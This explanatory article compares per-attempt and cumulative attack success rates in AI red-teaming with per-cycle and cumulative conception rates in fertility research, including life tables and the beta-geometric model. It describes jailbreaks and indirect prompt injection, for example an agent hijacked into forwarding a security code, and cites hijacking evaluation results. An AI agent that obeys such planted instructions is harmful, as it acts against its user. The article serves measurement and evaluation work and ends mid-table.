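# Per-attempt and cumulative success rates in AI red-teaming, compared with fertility research

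## What do the per-attempt and cumulative rates measure?

AI red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes it as a structured search for flaws, often with adversarial methods. Some of this work is exploratory, with testers looking for an example of a failure so that the developer can fix it. Testers also publish numbers, usually an attack success rate (ASR). This term can mean either the average chance that a single attempt succeeds (the per-attempt rate) or the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts (the cumulative rate). The same system can have a per-attempt rate of 1% and a cumulative rate above 60%.

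Fertility researchers make a very similar distinction between the chance that a couple conceives in one menstrual cycle and the chance that they conceive within, for example, a year of trying. The likeness is purely statistical, but close enough that methods from one field also work in the other.

### Goals, attempts and judges

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. The attacker is the user, who types the attack directly into the system.

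In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account on a person's behalf, read a lot of material written by other people. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message, hoping the agent will follow them against its user's interest, for instance by forwarding a security code to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this variety "indirect" prompt injection, and another common name is agent hijacking.

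In both kinds of test, a goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to one harmful request. An attempt is one try at that goal, and it might be a single query, a whole conversation or an agent's complete run at a task. A judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model.

### The menstrual cycle as a unit of trying

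A menstrual cycle lasts about four weeks and normally includes one ovulation, so a couple who have sex without contraception get roughly one chance to conceive per cycle. This makes the cycle a natural unit for counting attempts. Fecundability is the probability that a couple conceives in one such cycle. *The International Glossary on Infertility and Fertility Care, 2025* (Zegers-Hochschild, 2026) also requires the pregnancy to end in a live birth, and notes that population studies often use the monthly probability instead.

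Nobody can observe this probability for a particular couple. *Fecundability and Sterility by Age*, a study of Japanese couples, distinguishes fecundity, the biological ability to reproduce, from fecundability. Researchers cannot measure fecundity directly, but they can calculate fecundability from observed data. Red-teamers likewise have to estimate the chance that an attempt at a goal succeeds from the successes and failures they see.

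A single study can use both fertility measures. *Preconception and Early-Pregnancy Alcohol Consumption in Women and Men*, a cohort study, defines fecundability as the probability of conceiving per 28-day cycle, which corresponds to a per-attempt rate in red-teaming. It also classes couples as fertile if they conceived within 12 months, and as infertile if they tried for longer or used assisted reproduction. This classification is based on a cumulative outcome, since a couple counts as fertile whether they conceived in the first month or the eleventh.

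### Two fractions from one set of results

Suppose testers choose 50 goals and make 10 attempts at each, for 500 attempts in total. If 20 attempts succeed, the per-attempt rate is 20 out of 500, or 4%. The cumulative rate is the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once. If the 20 successes were all on the same 5 goals, the cumulative rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. If each success was on a different goal, it is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

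In symbols, let there be $n$ goals and $k$ attempts at each, and let $x_{it}$ equal 1 if attempt $t$ at goal $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{per-attempt rate} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{k} x_{it}, \qquad \text{cumulative rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t \le k} x_{it}.$$

The maximum in the second expression is 1 if at least one of the $k$ attempts at a goal succeeded. Both fractions estimate underlying probabilities, and the estimates can be far off when there are few goals. Papers often write the per-attempt rate as ASR or ASR@1 and the cumulative rate as ASR@k.

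By definition, the two rates are equal when each goal gets only one attempt ($k = 1$). For larger $k$, the cumulative rate is at least the per-attempt rate and at most $k$ times that rate. In the example, these limits are 4% and 40%. The cumulative rate would be 4% only if all ten attempts succeeded for two goals and none succeeded for the other 48.

In most jailbreak papers, "attack success rate" is a share of goals, although the name suggests the first fraction, a share of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the term misleading for this reason. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a common version of the formula, which counts a goal if the judge marks any response to it as successful. The paper describes the result as "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses".

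Counting the goals an attacker achieves leaves out how long each success took. Under the standard definition in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a success counts the same whether it took one query or the attacker's entire budget. The paper proposes a score that is lower when a successful attack takes more steps. Fertility researchers keep this information by recording time to pregnancy, the number of cycles a couple takes to conceive.

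Some sources count individual attempts instead of goals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines ASR as a per-attempt rate, the proportion of responses under attack that evaluators class as violating. The benchmark reports this alongside the proportion of violating responses to the same requests without an attack, because a model may already misbehave on them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses a per-attempt rate for prompt injection in web browsing. Its test gives an attacker 100 attempts in each environment, but the published figure, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, is the percentage of individual attacks that succeeded. The International AI Safety Report (2025), by contrast, gives a cumulative figure: sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half of the time when they have 10 attempts.

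The 1.4% figure is the share of single attacks that succeeded, and "around half" is the cumulative success rate after ten tries. The difference between them may reflect very different levels of safety, but these figures alone don't show whether it does.

Chouldechova and colleagues found no widely adopted vocabulary for the different ways of computing ASR. They use "one-shot" for a test with one response per goal and "Top-1 of K" for a test in which at least one of K responses must succeed. But in the paper that introduced the jailbreak method GPTFuzzer, "Top-1" means the success rate of the single best attack template across all the goals. This differs from "Top-1 of K" because the attacker must use the same template for every goal.

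### From one attempt to many

There is a simple formula that links the two rates in an idealised case. Take one goal, and suppose that every attempt at it has the same chance $p$ of success. Each attempt then fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that two in a row fail is $(1-p)\times(1-p)$, and the chance that all $k$ fail is $(1-p)^k$. The attacker gets through at least once in every other case, and the probability of that is

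$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The same arithmetic applies to a couple with a fixed 20% chance of conceiving in each cycle. The probability of twelve failures in a row is $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, so the couple has about a 93% chance of conceiving within twelve cycles.

| Chance per attempt ($p$) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
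| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | more than 99.9% |

While the cumulative chance of success is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. For example, ten attempts at 0.1% each give a cumulative chance of about 1%. Growth slows as the chance rises, because later attempts matter only if all the earlier ones failed. At 1% per attempt, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success.

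Repeated attempts can greatly increase the cumulative success rate without any improvement in the attack. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had, in effect, 392 responses per goal, while the older one had a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per response produces at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore could not establish which method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two medical treatments using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

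### What the formula assumes

The formula is exact for the case it describes, but applying it to the results of a whole test requires four assumptions, each of which can fail in real data.

The formula's most consequential assumption is probably that every case has the same $p$. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attempts to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The agent was built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each task and 80% after 25. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of failing all 25 attempts at a task would have been less than one in a billion. The tasks differed widely in difficulty, and such variation keeps the cumulative rate below what the formula gives for the average $p$.

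The attempts may also not be independent. If a model always gave the same response to the same input, repeating a failed attempt word for word would not raise the cumulative rate. Repetition can help because language models usually generate text partly at random. Even so, ten slight variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason. Similarly, a couple who work in different cities for a long time might fail to conceive in several cycles for that one reason.

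The third assumption is that nobody learns from earlier attempts. An adaptive attacker studies each refusal and changes the next attempt in response, so $p$ is not fixed. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe such attacks. Couples also adapt, for example by starting to use ovulation tests after a few months without conceiving.

Finally, the formula assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct, but small error rates accumulate over repeated attempts just as small chances of success do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, then over 100 independent responses per goal, it would record a success for about 63% of the goals on which the model never complied.

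### One exposure or a persistent attacker

The per-attempt rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how often an ordinary exposure leads to a successful attack. If a company's email agent will receive 10,000 messages with hidden instructions over a year, and the per-attempt rate is 1%, the company should expect about 100 hijackings. This estimate doesn't need the formula's assumptions, because the expected total is the number of messages times their average chance of hijacking the agent, even if some messages are far more dangerous than others and their outcomes are related. It does require that the test used a mix of attacks like the one the company will face.

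The cumulative rate is useful for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker with a particular goal. Someone who wants an answer to one harmful request needs to succeed only once, and ninety-nine refusals beforehand may only have delayed them. NIST similarly argues that when an attacker can repeatedly target an agent with little effort or expense, a test with several attempts may give a more realistic estimate of the risk. Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that any meaningful safety guarantee should account for the cumulative probability of failure under repeated use.

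A cumulative rate cannot be interpreted without its $k$, and the useful value of $k$ depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a service suspends accounts after five suspicious requests, an attacker with one account gets only a handful of attempts, so a rate over 100 attempts would overstate what that person can do. Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer has no such limit, and even 100 attempts may be too few to represent what they can do.

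## How do fertility researchers measure the chance of conception per cycle and over many cycles?

Fertility researchers study large groups of couples to estimate their average fecundability and how widely it varies. Couples stop trying once they conceive, so each attempt to have a child gives researchers at most one success to count. Leridon (2007) points out in *Studies of fertility and fecundity* that estimating one couple's fecundability would take data on many pregnancies; the couple may want only two or three children. A red-teamer, by contrast, can make all ten planned attempts at a goal even if the first one succeeds.

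### A measure from the 1920s

The Italian demographer and statistician Corrado Gini developed the concept of fecundability in the 1920s. Birth rates in Europe were falling, and according to Leridon, Gini thought that a biological decline in the ability to reproduce might be responsible. He could not test this using birth rates, since they also fall when couples choose to have fewer children. He needed to measure how likely couples are to conceive when they have sex and do nothing to prevent pregnancy.

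His solution required only a count of first births by month of marriage. Suppose that couples start trying when they marry, and let $n_i$ be the number of births nine months after month $i$, which is roughly the number of conceptions in month $i$. Smith and Keyfitz (2013), in *First Investigations on the Fecundability of a Woman*, present Gini's index as an approximate measure of average fecundability among women having a first child. Over $y$ months it is

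$$F = \frac{n_1 - n_{y+1}}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_y}.$$

If 1,000 couples each have a 20% chance of conceiving per month, 200 conceive in the first month and 160 of the remaining 800 in the second. With $y = 1$, the index is $(200-160)/200$, or 20%. The calculation doesn't use the number of marriages, which was convenient, but it means that sterile couples don't affect the result. Smith and Keyfitz note that if the chance of conception varies between women but stays constant for each woman, the index approaches the average for the non-sterile population only.

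Marriage was also an unreliable starting point. Some couples conceived before the wedding, and excluding them would remove some of the most fertile couples from the sample. In 1950 and 1956 the American doctor and demographer Christopher Tietze published surveys that measured time to conception from marriage or from the end of contraception. His data had too many conceptions in the first few months. Leridon suspects that couples who had waited a month or two reported no wait, or that some couples later described accidental pregnancies as planned.

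Demographers mostly wanted fecundability, the monthly chance of conception, for population models. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* (2024), for example, simulates women's reproductive lives in populations without birth control, using an approach that goes back to the French demographer Louis Henry. The simulation needs three inputs: age at marriage, fecundability, and the length of the infertile period after each birth.

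Epidemiologists wanted to know why some couples take longer than others to conceive, and in the 1980s they took their own approach. Leridon cites a 1986 paper by Donna Baird, Allen Wilcox and Clarice Weinberg on using time to pregnancy to study environmental exposures as a common reference for this work. Time to pregnancy suited epidemiologists because couples can report it directly. They hoped to tell couples how much longer conception was likely to take if, for example, the man smoked.

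### Which couples each design misses

In a prospective cohort, researchers recruit couples before or soon after they stop using contraception, then contact each couple at intervals until the woman conceives, the couple start fertility treatment or the study ends. This records failures to conceive as well as conceptions, and couples don't have to recall how long they took to conceive. Sterile couples can take part, so researchers can estimate how common sterility is. *Increased infertility with age in men and women* (2004), a prospective study of 782 couples from seven European centres for natural family planning, estimated that about 1% of couples were sterile.

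It is hard to recruit couples just as they start trying to conceive. Keiding, Ali and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Use of Time to Pregnancy for Estimating and Monitoring Human Fecundity* that most prospective studies therefore admit couples who have already been trying for a while. By then, many of the most fertile couples have conceived and can no longer join. In *Modifiable Risk Factor Score and Fecundability in a Preconception Cohort in Singapore* (2023), 389 of the 937 women had been trying for more than three months when they joined, and only 43% of the cohort conceived during the year of follow-up.

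Entry rules can also exclude the least fertile couples. *Mental health of couples affects fertility, modified by socioeconomic status* (2025) draws on a Shanghai cohort that initially enrolled 1,179 couples. The cohort excluded couples who had tried for more than a year without success or had sought medical help for infertility, which probably removed most of the sterile couples who already suspected a problem. No study of couples planning a pregnancy includes those who conceive by accident.

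The most detailed prospective studies collect daily urine samples and records of intercourse, which researchers can use to estimate the chance of conception on each day of the cycle. Because this asks a lot of volunteers, the people who agree may not be typical. Slama, Ducot and colleagues (2004), in *Studying Human Fertility and Environmental Exposures*, accept the advantages of such studies but have reservations about treating them as the gold standard.

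A retrospective study is much cheaper. Researchers ask pregnant women or mothers how long they took to conceive. The answers tend to cluster at round numbers such as three or six months, but a more serious problem is that every couple in the sample succeeded. Suppose that 10 couples in 100 are sterile and the other 90 each have a 20% chance per cycle. In the whole group, 18% conceive in the first cycle and 84% within twelve. A study of the resulting pregnancies would give 20% and 93%, because it would exclude the sterile couples however large its sample was. A collection of successful jailbreaks has the same defect. It can show how many attempts each success took, but not how many goals the attackers never reached.

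Some retrospective studies avoid this problem by asking about every period of unprotected sex, whether or not it led to a pregnancy, but they still rely on memory. *Infertility prevalence and the methods of estimation from 1990 to 2021* (Cox, Thoma and colleagues, 2022) calls this method the historical prospective approach.

In the third design, called current duration, researchers ask couples who are currently trying to conceive how long they have been trying. The sample includes sterile couples, and researchers don't need to follow anyone up. But couples who take longer to conceive are heavily over-represented, because a couple who take two years are available for interview far longer than a couple who take one month.

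Researchers can correct for this if couples start trying at a steady rate. If 100 couples begin every month, and 24 of those who began a year ago are still trying on the day of the survey, then 24% of couples take longer than a year. The count at each duration therefore gives the share of couples still trying after that long. Keiding and colleagues applied this reasoning to a French telephone survey with 867 observations and estimated a median time to pregnancy of 5.35 months, with 24% of couples not pregnant after twelve months.

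The method is most vulnerable to errors in the number of couples who have only just started trying, because it divides every later count by that number. Keiding and colleagues also applied it to general household surveys. These had no question about when couples began trying for a baby, so the researchers used the date the couple moved in together. The estimated share not pregnant after a year was a plausible 29% for Indonesia in 2012 but an implausible 80% for Colombia in 2009, presumably because many couples did not want a child as soon as they lived together.

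Published infertility figures vary widely, partly because of study design. *Pregnancy Intention, Changes in Pregnancy Intention, and Pregnancy Incidence Among Female Nurses* (2023) reports a current-duration estimate that 33.7% of those actively trying would not conceive within 12 months, which it notes is substantially higher than US surveillance data based on a method known to underestimate infertility. Design does not seem to explain all of the variation. Cox and colleagues combined 43 estimates of how many people were infertile in a given period and arrived at 12.6%. The individual estimates they reviewed ranged from 1.6% to 34.0%, and the range stayed wide even after they accounted for differences in method and study population.

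### The life table

Researchers who have followed a group of couples can get both rates from a life table. The technique comes from the study of mortality, with conception taking the place of death. Here is an invented example with 200 couples, some of whom leave the study between cycles:

| Cycle | Couples trying | Conceived | Left before the next cycle | Conditional rate | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
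| 1 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 130 | 26 | 4 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 100 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 0 | 10% | 57% |

The conditional rate is the number of conceptions in a cycle divided by the number of couples who were still trying in it. To get the cumulative share, one multiplies the chances of failure. In the first cycle 70% of couples fail to conceive, and 80% of those fail again in the second, which leaves 56% not pregnant and 44% pregnant. If $r_t$ couples are trying in cycle $t$ and $c_t$ of them conceive, then

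$$h_t = \frac{c_t}{r_t}, \qquad \text{cumulative share after } k \text{ cycles} = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the conditional rate. When $h_t$ has the same value $p$ in every cycle, this becomes the formula $1-(1-p)^k$. The life table lets the rate change from one cycle to the next, so it works even if couples differ greatly.

The life table also uses data from couples who leave the study. In the example, 109 of the original 200 couples conceived, or 55%, but this calculation counts all 19 leavers as if they had stayed and failed. Excluding them gives 60%, but ignores the cycles in which they tried and failed. The life table includes each couple for as long as the researchers observed them, which gives 57%. This estimate is right if the leavers would have conceived at about the same rate as the couples who stayed, which is doubtful when people leave to start fertility treatment.

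The correction can be large. *Impact of preconception enrollment on birth enrollment and timing of exposure assessment*, an analysis from the US National Children's Study, reports that the chance of conceiving within a year of screening, among women who were trying, was 76% before adjusting for loss to follow-up and 86% after. The study also shows the difficulty of enrolling women when they start trying, because 23 of the 188 who were trying had already conceived by the day of screening.

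Average fecundability in the starting group corresponds to the conditional rate in the first cycle, before anyone has conceived and left. In the invented example, this is 30%. Dividing all the conceptions by all the cycles gives only 109 out of 510, or 21%, because couples who conceive quickly contribute one or two cycles while slower couples contribute many. This pooled rate falls further the longer the study runs. The Pearl index, named after the American biologist Raymond Pearl, also combines periods of different lengths and has the same drawback.

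*Time to pregnancy* (Gnoth et al., 2003) followed 346 women in Germany from their first cycle of trying to conceive. The right-hand column below is calculated from the study's cumulative figures and gives the constant rate per cycle that would account for each rise.

| Cycles of trying | Cumulative share pregnant | Average conditional rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 68% | 28% |
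| 6 | 81% | 16% |
| 12 | 92% | 13% |

If every couple had kept a 38% chance of conceiving in every cycle, about one in 300 would not have conceived within twelve cycles. The actual figure was about one in 12. The more fertile couples conceive first, so the average chance among those still trying keeps falling.

These are close to the best results that couples can expect without treatment, because the women used natural family planning to track their fertile days and could time intercourse accordingly. *Achieving Pregnancy Using Primary Care Interventions to Identify the Fertile Window* (2018) reports on a similar group. Among 181 women who were trying to conceive from the first cycle in which they used the method, 66% were pregnant after three cycles, 80% after six and 84% after twelve. The first two figures almost match the German ones. Among all 256 participants, the share after twelve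 cycles was 78%, because the count began before some of them were trying to conceive. The participants were 93% Catholic and 80% college graduates, so they were not representative of the population either.

### The fecundability ratio

To test whether something affects fertility, epidemiologists usually use the fecundability ratio, which is the per-cycle chance of conception among exposed couples divided by the chance among unexposed couples. A ratio of 0.5 means that exposed couples are half as likely to conceive in any given cycle, and any ratio below 1 means that they tend to take longer to conceive. Researchers normally estimate the ratio from the conditional rates, comparing couples who have been trying for the same length of time, and assume that it is the same in every cycle.

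Some statistical models compare odds instead of probabilities. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 1 to 4 for a 20% chance and 1 to 9 for a 10% chance. The ratio of the 10% chance to the 20% chance is 0.50, while the ratio of their odds is 0.44. The two ratios differ little when the chances are low.

Han, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *In utero exposure to polychlorinated biphenyls is associated with decreased fecundability*, used the ratio to study PCBs, industrial chemicals that build up in fish and that the United States banned in the 1970s. They used blood measurements from women who ate Great Lakes fish to estimate their daughters' exposure to PCBs before birth. They then interviewed 151 of the daughters about their attempts to conceive and obtained usable data on 252 periods of unprotected sex, 20 of which had not led to a pregnancy.

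Compared with the daughters who had the lowest prenatal exposure, the middle group had a fecundability ratio of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.99) and the highest group had a ratio of 0.42 (0.20 to 0.88). This means the chance of conceiving in a given cycle was perhaps 40% lower in the middle group and 58% lower in the highest. But the middle group's interval is wide enough to include both a trivial effect and a very large one, and the exposures were estimated many years later.

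The Singapore cohort is more recent and followed women prospectively. Its researchers scored each woman on modifiable risk factors. Within a year, 3 of the 23 women at the worst level conceived (13%), compared with 398 of the other 914 (44%), a ratio of about 0.30 between the cumulative shares. If all the women had tried for twelve cycles and those within each group had the same chance of conceiving per cycle, the per-cycle chances would be 1.2% and 4.7%, a ratio of about 0.25. This conversion is rough. It doesn't adjust for age or other differences between the groups, and with only three conceptions in one group, chance could have changed the result substantially.

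The per-cycle ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on how long the study ran. If exposed couples have a 10% chance of conceiving per cycle and unexposed couples have a 20% chance, the exposed couples are half as likely to conceive in the first cycle, but after twelve cycles 72% of them have conceived, compared with 93% of the unexposed couples. A tester comparing two versions of an AI model could use a per-attempt ratio in the same way.

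### When to investigate infertility

The World Health Organization defines infertility as the failure to achieve a pregnancy after 12 months or more of regular unprotected sex. Cox and colleagues note that clinical recommendations generally call for tests and care to begin at about the same point. *Time to Pregnancy* (Sozou and Hartshorne, 2012) describes the trade-off in setting any such threshold. Doctors who investigate early will spend money and effort on couples who would have conceived anyway. If they wait, some couples will have fewer children than they wanted, or lose their chance of having any.

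A doctor advising a couple who have not conceived yet needs to know their chance in the next cycle and their chance over a longer period. In the German cohort, 19% of couples were still waiting after six cycles. Their chance in the next cycle was only about 13%, but more than half of them (11 of the 19 percentage points) conceived by the twelfth cycle, so the low chance per cycle was a weaker reason for immediate tests than it might seem. The whole cohort's 92% success rate over twelve cycles would be far too optimistic a forecast for these couples, since most of the couples it counts had conceived in the first six cycles.

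Waiting is less likely to lead to conception in the second year than in the first. In the 2018 cohort, the cumulative conception rate among the 181 women rose from 84% after twelve cycles to 90% after twenty-four. This implies that between a third and two-fifths of those who had not conceived in the first year did so in the second, but so few women remained that the estimate is uncertain.

A full year without conceiving is limited evidence about a couple's fecundability, or chance of conceiving per cycle. Sozou and Hartshorne calculate that a couple with a healthy 17.5% chance per cycle still has a one in ten chance of not conceiving within twelve cycles, while a couple with only a 1.84% chance per cycle has a one in five chance of conceiving in that time. They therefore treat a couple's fecundability as uncertain, starting with the distribution in the couple's population and using Bayes'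 theorem to update it after each failed cycle.

They found the 12-cycle threshold reasonably robust, but the best threshold depends on the population and on whether the doctor cares more about the chance of conception in the next cycle or over the next twelve. They suggest that a shorter wait may be appropriate for women over 35, because fertility declines during the wait. When the model left out this decline, couples counted as subfertile up to two cycles later.

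## Why does the chance of conception fall after each failed cycle?

In the German cohort, the conditional rate fell from 38% in the first cycle of trying to about 13% in the second half of the year. It could have fallen just as far even if each couple's own chance had stayed the same, because the most fertile couples tend to conceive first and leave the group.

This process is called selection, and it also occurs outside fertility. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe it in mortality, where the people, animals or machines at highest risk tend to die or fail first. As a result, a population's death rate can change over time very differently from the risk of any individual in it.

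The chance of conception falls after each failed cycle because some couples are less likely to conceive than others, and these couples make up a growing share of those still trying. Sozou and Hartshorne compare trying to conceive to throwing a die until a six comes up. If every couple had the same die, only luck would determine who was still throwing after ten throws, and the chance of a six on the eleventh would still be one in six.

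### Two kinds of couple

Suppose that 1,000 couples start trying to conceive at the same time. Half have a 30% chance in each cycle and half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change.

| Cycle | 30% couples still trying | 5% couples still trying | Conditional rate | Conceived by end of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 350 | 475 | 15.6% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 245 | 451 | 13.8% | 40.0% |
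| 6 | 84 | 387 | 9.5% | 57.4% |
| 12 | 10 | 284 | 5.8% | 72.3% |

In the first cycle, 150 of the more fertile couples conceive, compared with 25 of the less fertile. By the twelfth cycle, the more fertile couples make up 3% of those still trying, so the conditional rate has fallen almost to 5%.

If all 1,000 couples had a 17.5% chance per cycle, the same number would conceive in the first cycle as in the mixed group, but 90% would conceive within twelve cycles instead of 72%. In the mixed group, about 99% of the more fertile couples and 46% of the less fertile conceive within twelve cycles. Raising the chance from 17.5% to 30% for half the couples adds few conceptions over a year, because most of them would have conceived anyway, and this doesn't make up for the many conceptions lost by lowering the other half's chance to 5%. The formula $1-(1-p)^k$, applied to the average chance, therefore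 gives too high a cumulative rate when couples differ.

The first fall in the rate depends only on the average chance $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how widely the chances are spread. If each couple's chance stays fixed, the conditional rate in the second cycle is

$$h_2 = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}.$$

In the example, every couple is 12.5 percentage points from the average, so the variance is $0.125^2$, or about 0.0156. Dividing by 0.825 gives a fall of 1.9 points, from 17.5% to 15.6%. The first-cycle rate alone does not show this spread, so nobody can use it alone to calculate the rate for the second cycle or over a year.

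The same figures also apply to a single couple. If they don't know which kind they are, they start with a 50% chance of being one of the more fertile couples. After six failed cycles, that probability falls to 14%, and their chance of conceiving in the seventh cycle is 8.4%. Their fertility hasn't changed, but the failures are evidence that it was low all along.

Tietze used a similar model in 1959. Potter, McCann and Sakoda, in *Selective Fecundability and Contraceptive Effectiveness*, report that he assumed 60% of women had a 50% chance of conceiving per month, 38% had a 10% chance and 2% had a 1% chance. The model was crude but came reasonably close to the waiting times in two large samples of American women. It implies that women who have not yet conceived have, on average, a 34% chance of conceiving in the first month and a 9% chance in the thirteenth.

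### The beta-geometric model

The beta-geometric model assumes that couples' chances of conceiving in a given cycle vary continuously between 0 and 1, which is presumably more realistic than sorting couples into two or three groups. Singh, Pudir and Maheshwari credit Louis Henry with proposing the model in 1957 (*Parameter estimation of beta-geometric model with application to human fecundability data*, 2014). Robert Potter and M. P. Parker fitted it to American couples' waiting times in 1964, and Clarice Weinberg and Beth Gladen adapted it in 1986 to studies that compare groups of couples. Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to repeated jailbreak attempts.

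The model makes two assumptions. Each couple has a fixed chance $p$ of conceiving per cycle, and across couples these chances follow a beta distribution, whose density is

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1.$$

The two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ set the shape of the distribution, and $B(a,b)$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The average chance is $a/(a+b)$. For a given average, a larger $a+b$ means the couples' chances are more alike.

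A couple with chance $p$ are still trying at the start of cycle $t$ if they have failed $t-1$ times, which has probability $(1-p)^{t-1}$. To find how the chances are distributed among the couples still trying, one multiplies the original density by this probability. The result is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+t-2},$$

which is another beta distribution, with the same $a$ but with $b+t-1$ in place of $b$. Each failed cycle simply adds 1 to $b$. The conditional rate is the average of the new distribution:

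$$h_t = \frac{a}{a+b+t-1}.$$

This starts at $a/(a+b)$ and falls in every cycle, steeply at first and then more slowly.

Potter and colleagues used $a = 3.48$ and $b = 17.89$, which the demographer Anrudh Jain had fitted to the time from marriage to first conception among 2,190 women in Taichung, Taiwan. With these values, the average chance of conception was 16.3% per month at the start. Among women who had not yet conceived, it fell to 12.7% after six months, 10.4% after twelve and 5.0% after forty-eight.

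The share of couples still waiting after $N$ cycles is the product of the chances of failure in each cycle:

$$S(N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N}\frac{b+t-1}{a+b+t-1} = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. It allows the long product to collapse into four terms, because $\Gamma(x+1) = x\,\Gamma(x)$. When $N$ is large, the ratio $\Gamma(b+N)/\Gamma(a+b+N)$ is close to $N^{-a}$, so

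$$S(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}.$$

If all couples had the same chance, the share still waiting would shrink by a constant factor in every cycle. Under the beta-geometric model it shrinks far more slowly. Doubling the number of cycles divides it by about $2^a$, which means that it halves if $a$ is 1. The following three populations all have an average chance of 20% in the first cycle:

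| Distribution of chances | Conditional rate in cycle 12 | Still waiting after 12 cycles | Still waiting after 96 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All couples at 20% | 20% | 6.9% | less than one in a billion |
| Beta, $a = 4$, $b = 16$ | 12.9% | 12.3% | 0.06% |
| Beta, $a = 1$, $b = 4$ | 6.3% | 25% | 4% |

The last column shows how much populations with the same first-cycle conception rate can differ after 96 cycles, though few couples would try for that long (more than seven years). The difference comes from the least fertile couples. After $N$ cycles, nearly all couples whose chance per cycle was well above $1/N$ have conceived, so most of those still trying have a chance around $1/N$ or lower. The density near zero is proportional to $p^{a-1}$, so the share of couples with a chance below $1/N$ is roughly proportional to $N^{-a}$. The value of $b$ affects the size of this share but not how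 quickly it falls as $N$ grows.

The model can be checked against Weinberg and Gladen's data on 586 women who had all become pregnant, reanalysed by Paul (2005) in *Testing Goodness Of Fit Of The Geometric Distribution*. Of the women still trying in each cycle, 39% conceived in the first, 34% in the second, 31% in the third and 26% in the fourth. The rate then varies irregularly, with a peak in the sixth cycle that probably reflects women rounding their answers to half a year. It averages 17% over cycles seven to eleven.

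To test whether all couples could have the same chance of conceiving, Paul simulated 500 data sets in which they did. None supported the beta-geometric model as strongly as the real data did. His fitted curve starts at an average of 36.6% in the first cycle but declines too slowly, and is still at 21% in the eleventh. One reason is that he treated the 28 women who took twelve or more cycles as if they had all conceived in the twelfth.

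Estimates of the spread vary greatly between populations. The Japanese data in *Fecundability and Sterility by Age* include women who had not yet conceived. In every age group except women over 40, of whom there were only 21, the beta model fitted these data better than a model with the same chance for every woman. For all ages together, the estimates were $a = 0.94$ and $b = 6.22$. These give an average chance of 13% at the start, not far below that of the Taichung women, but only 5% after twelve failed months, half the Taichung figure.

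At the other extreme, Singh and colleagues fitted the model to 3,767 women in a national survey of India and got values of about 21 and 414. These imply almost no variation between couples, since the average chance would fall only from 4.8% to 4.7% after twelve months without conceiving. The couples are unlikely to have been so alike. The study counted months from marriage, and if many brides were very young or saw little of their husbands at first, their chances may have risen in the early months and hidden the effect of selection.

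### Couples who cannot conceive

Under the beta-geometric model every couple would conceive eventually, because none has a chance of exactly zero. Some real couples are sterile. To include them, suppose that a share $r$ of couples, the resistant fraction, have no chance at all and that the rest follow the beta-geometric model. The cumulative rate after $N$ cycles is then

$$(1-r)\,\bigl(1-S(N)\bigr),$$

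which can never exceed $1-r$. If 5% of couples are sterile, no amount of trying will take the cumulative rate above 95%.

A small share of sterile couples has little effect on the average chance of conception at first, but after enough failed cycles they make up most of the couples who have not conceived. In one of Sozou and Hartshorne's examples, 1% of couples are sterile, and the others are fairly alike, with an average chance of conceiving of 33% per cycle.

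| Failed cycles so far | Sterile share of those still trying | Chance of conceiving in next cycle | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 33% | 0% |
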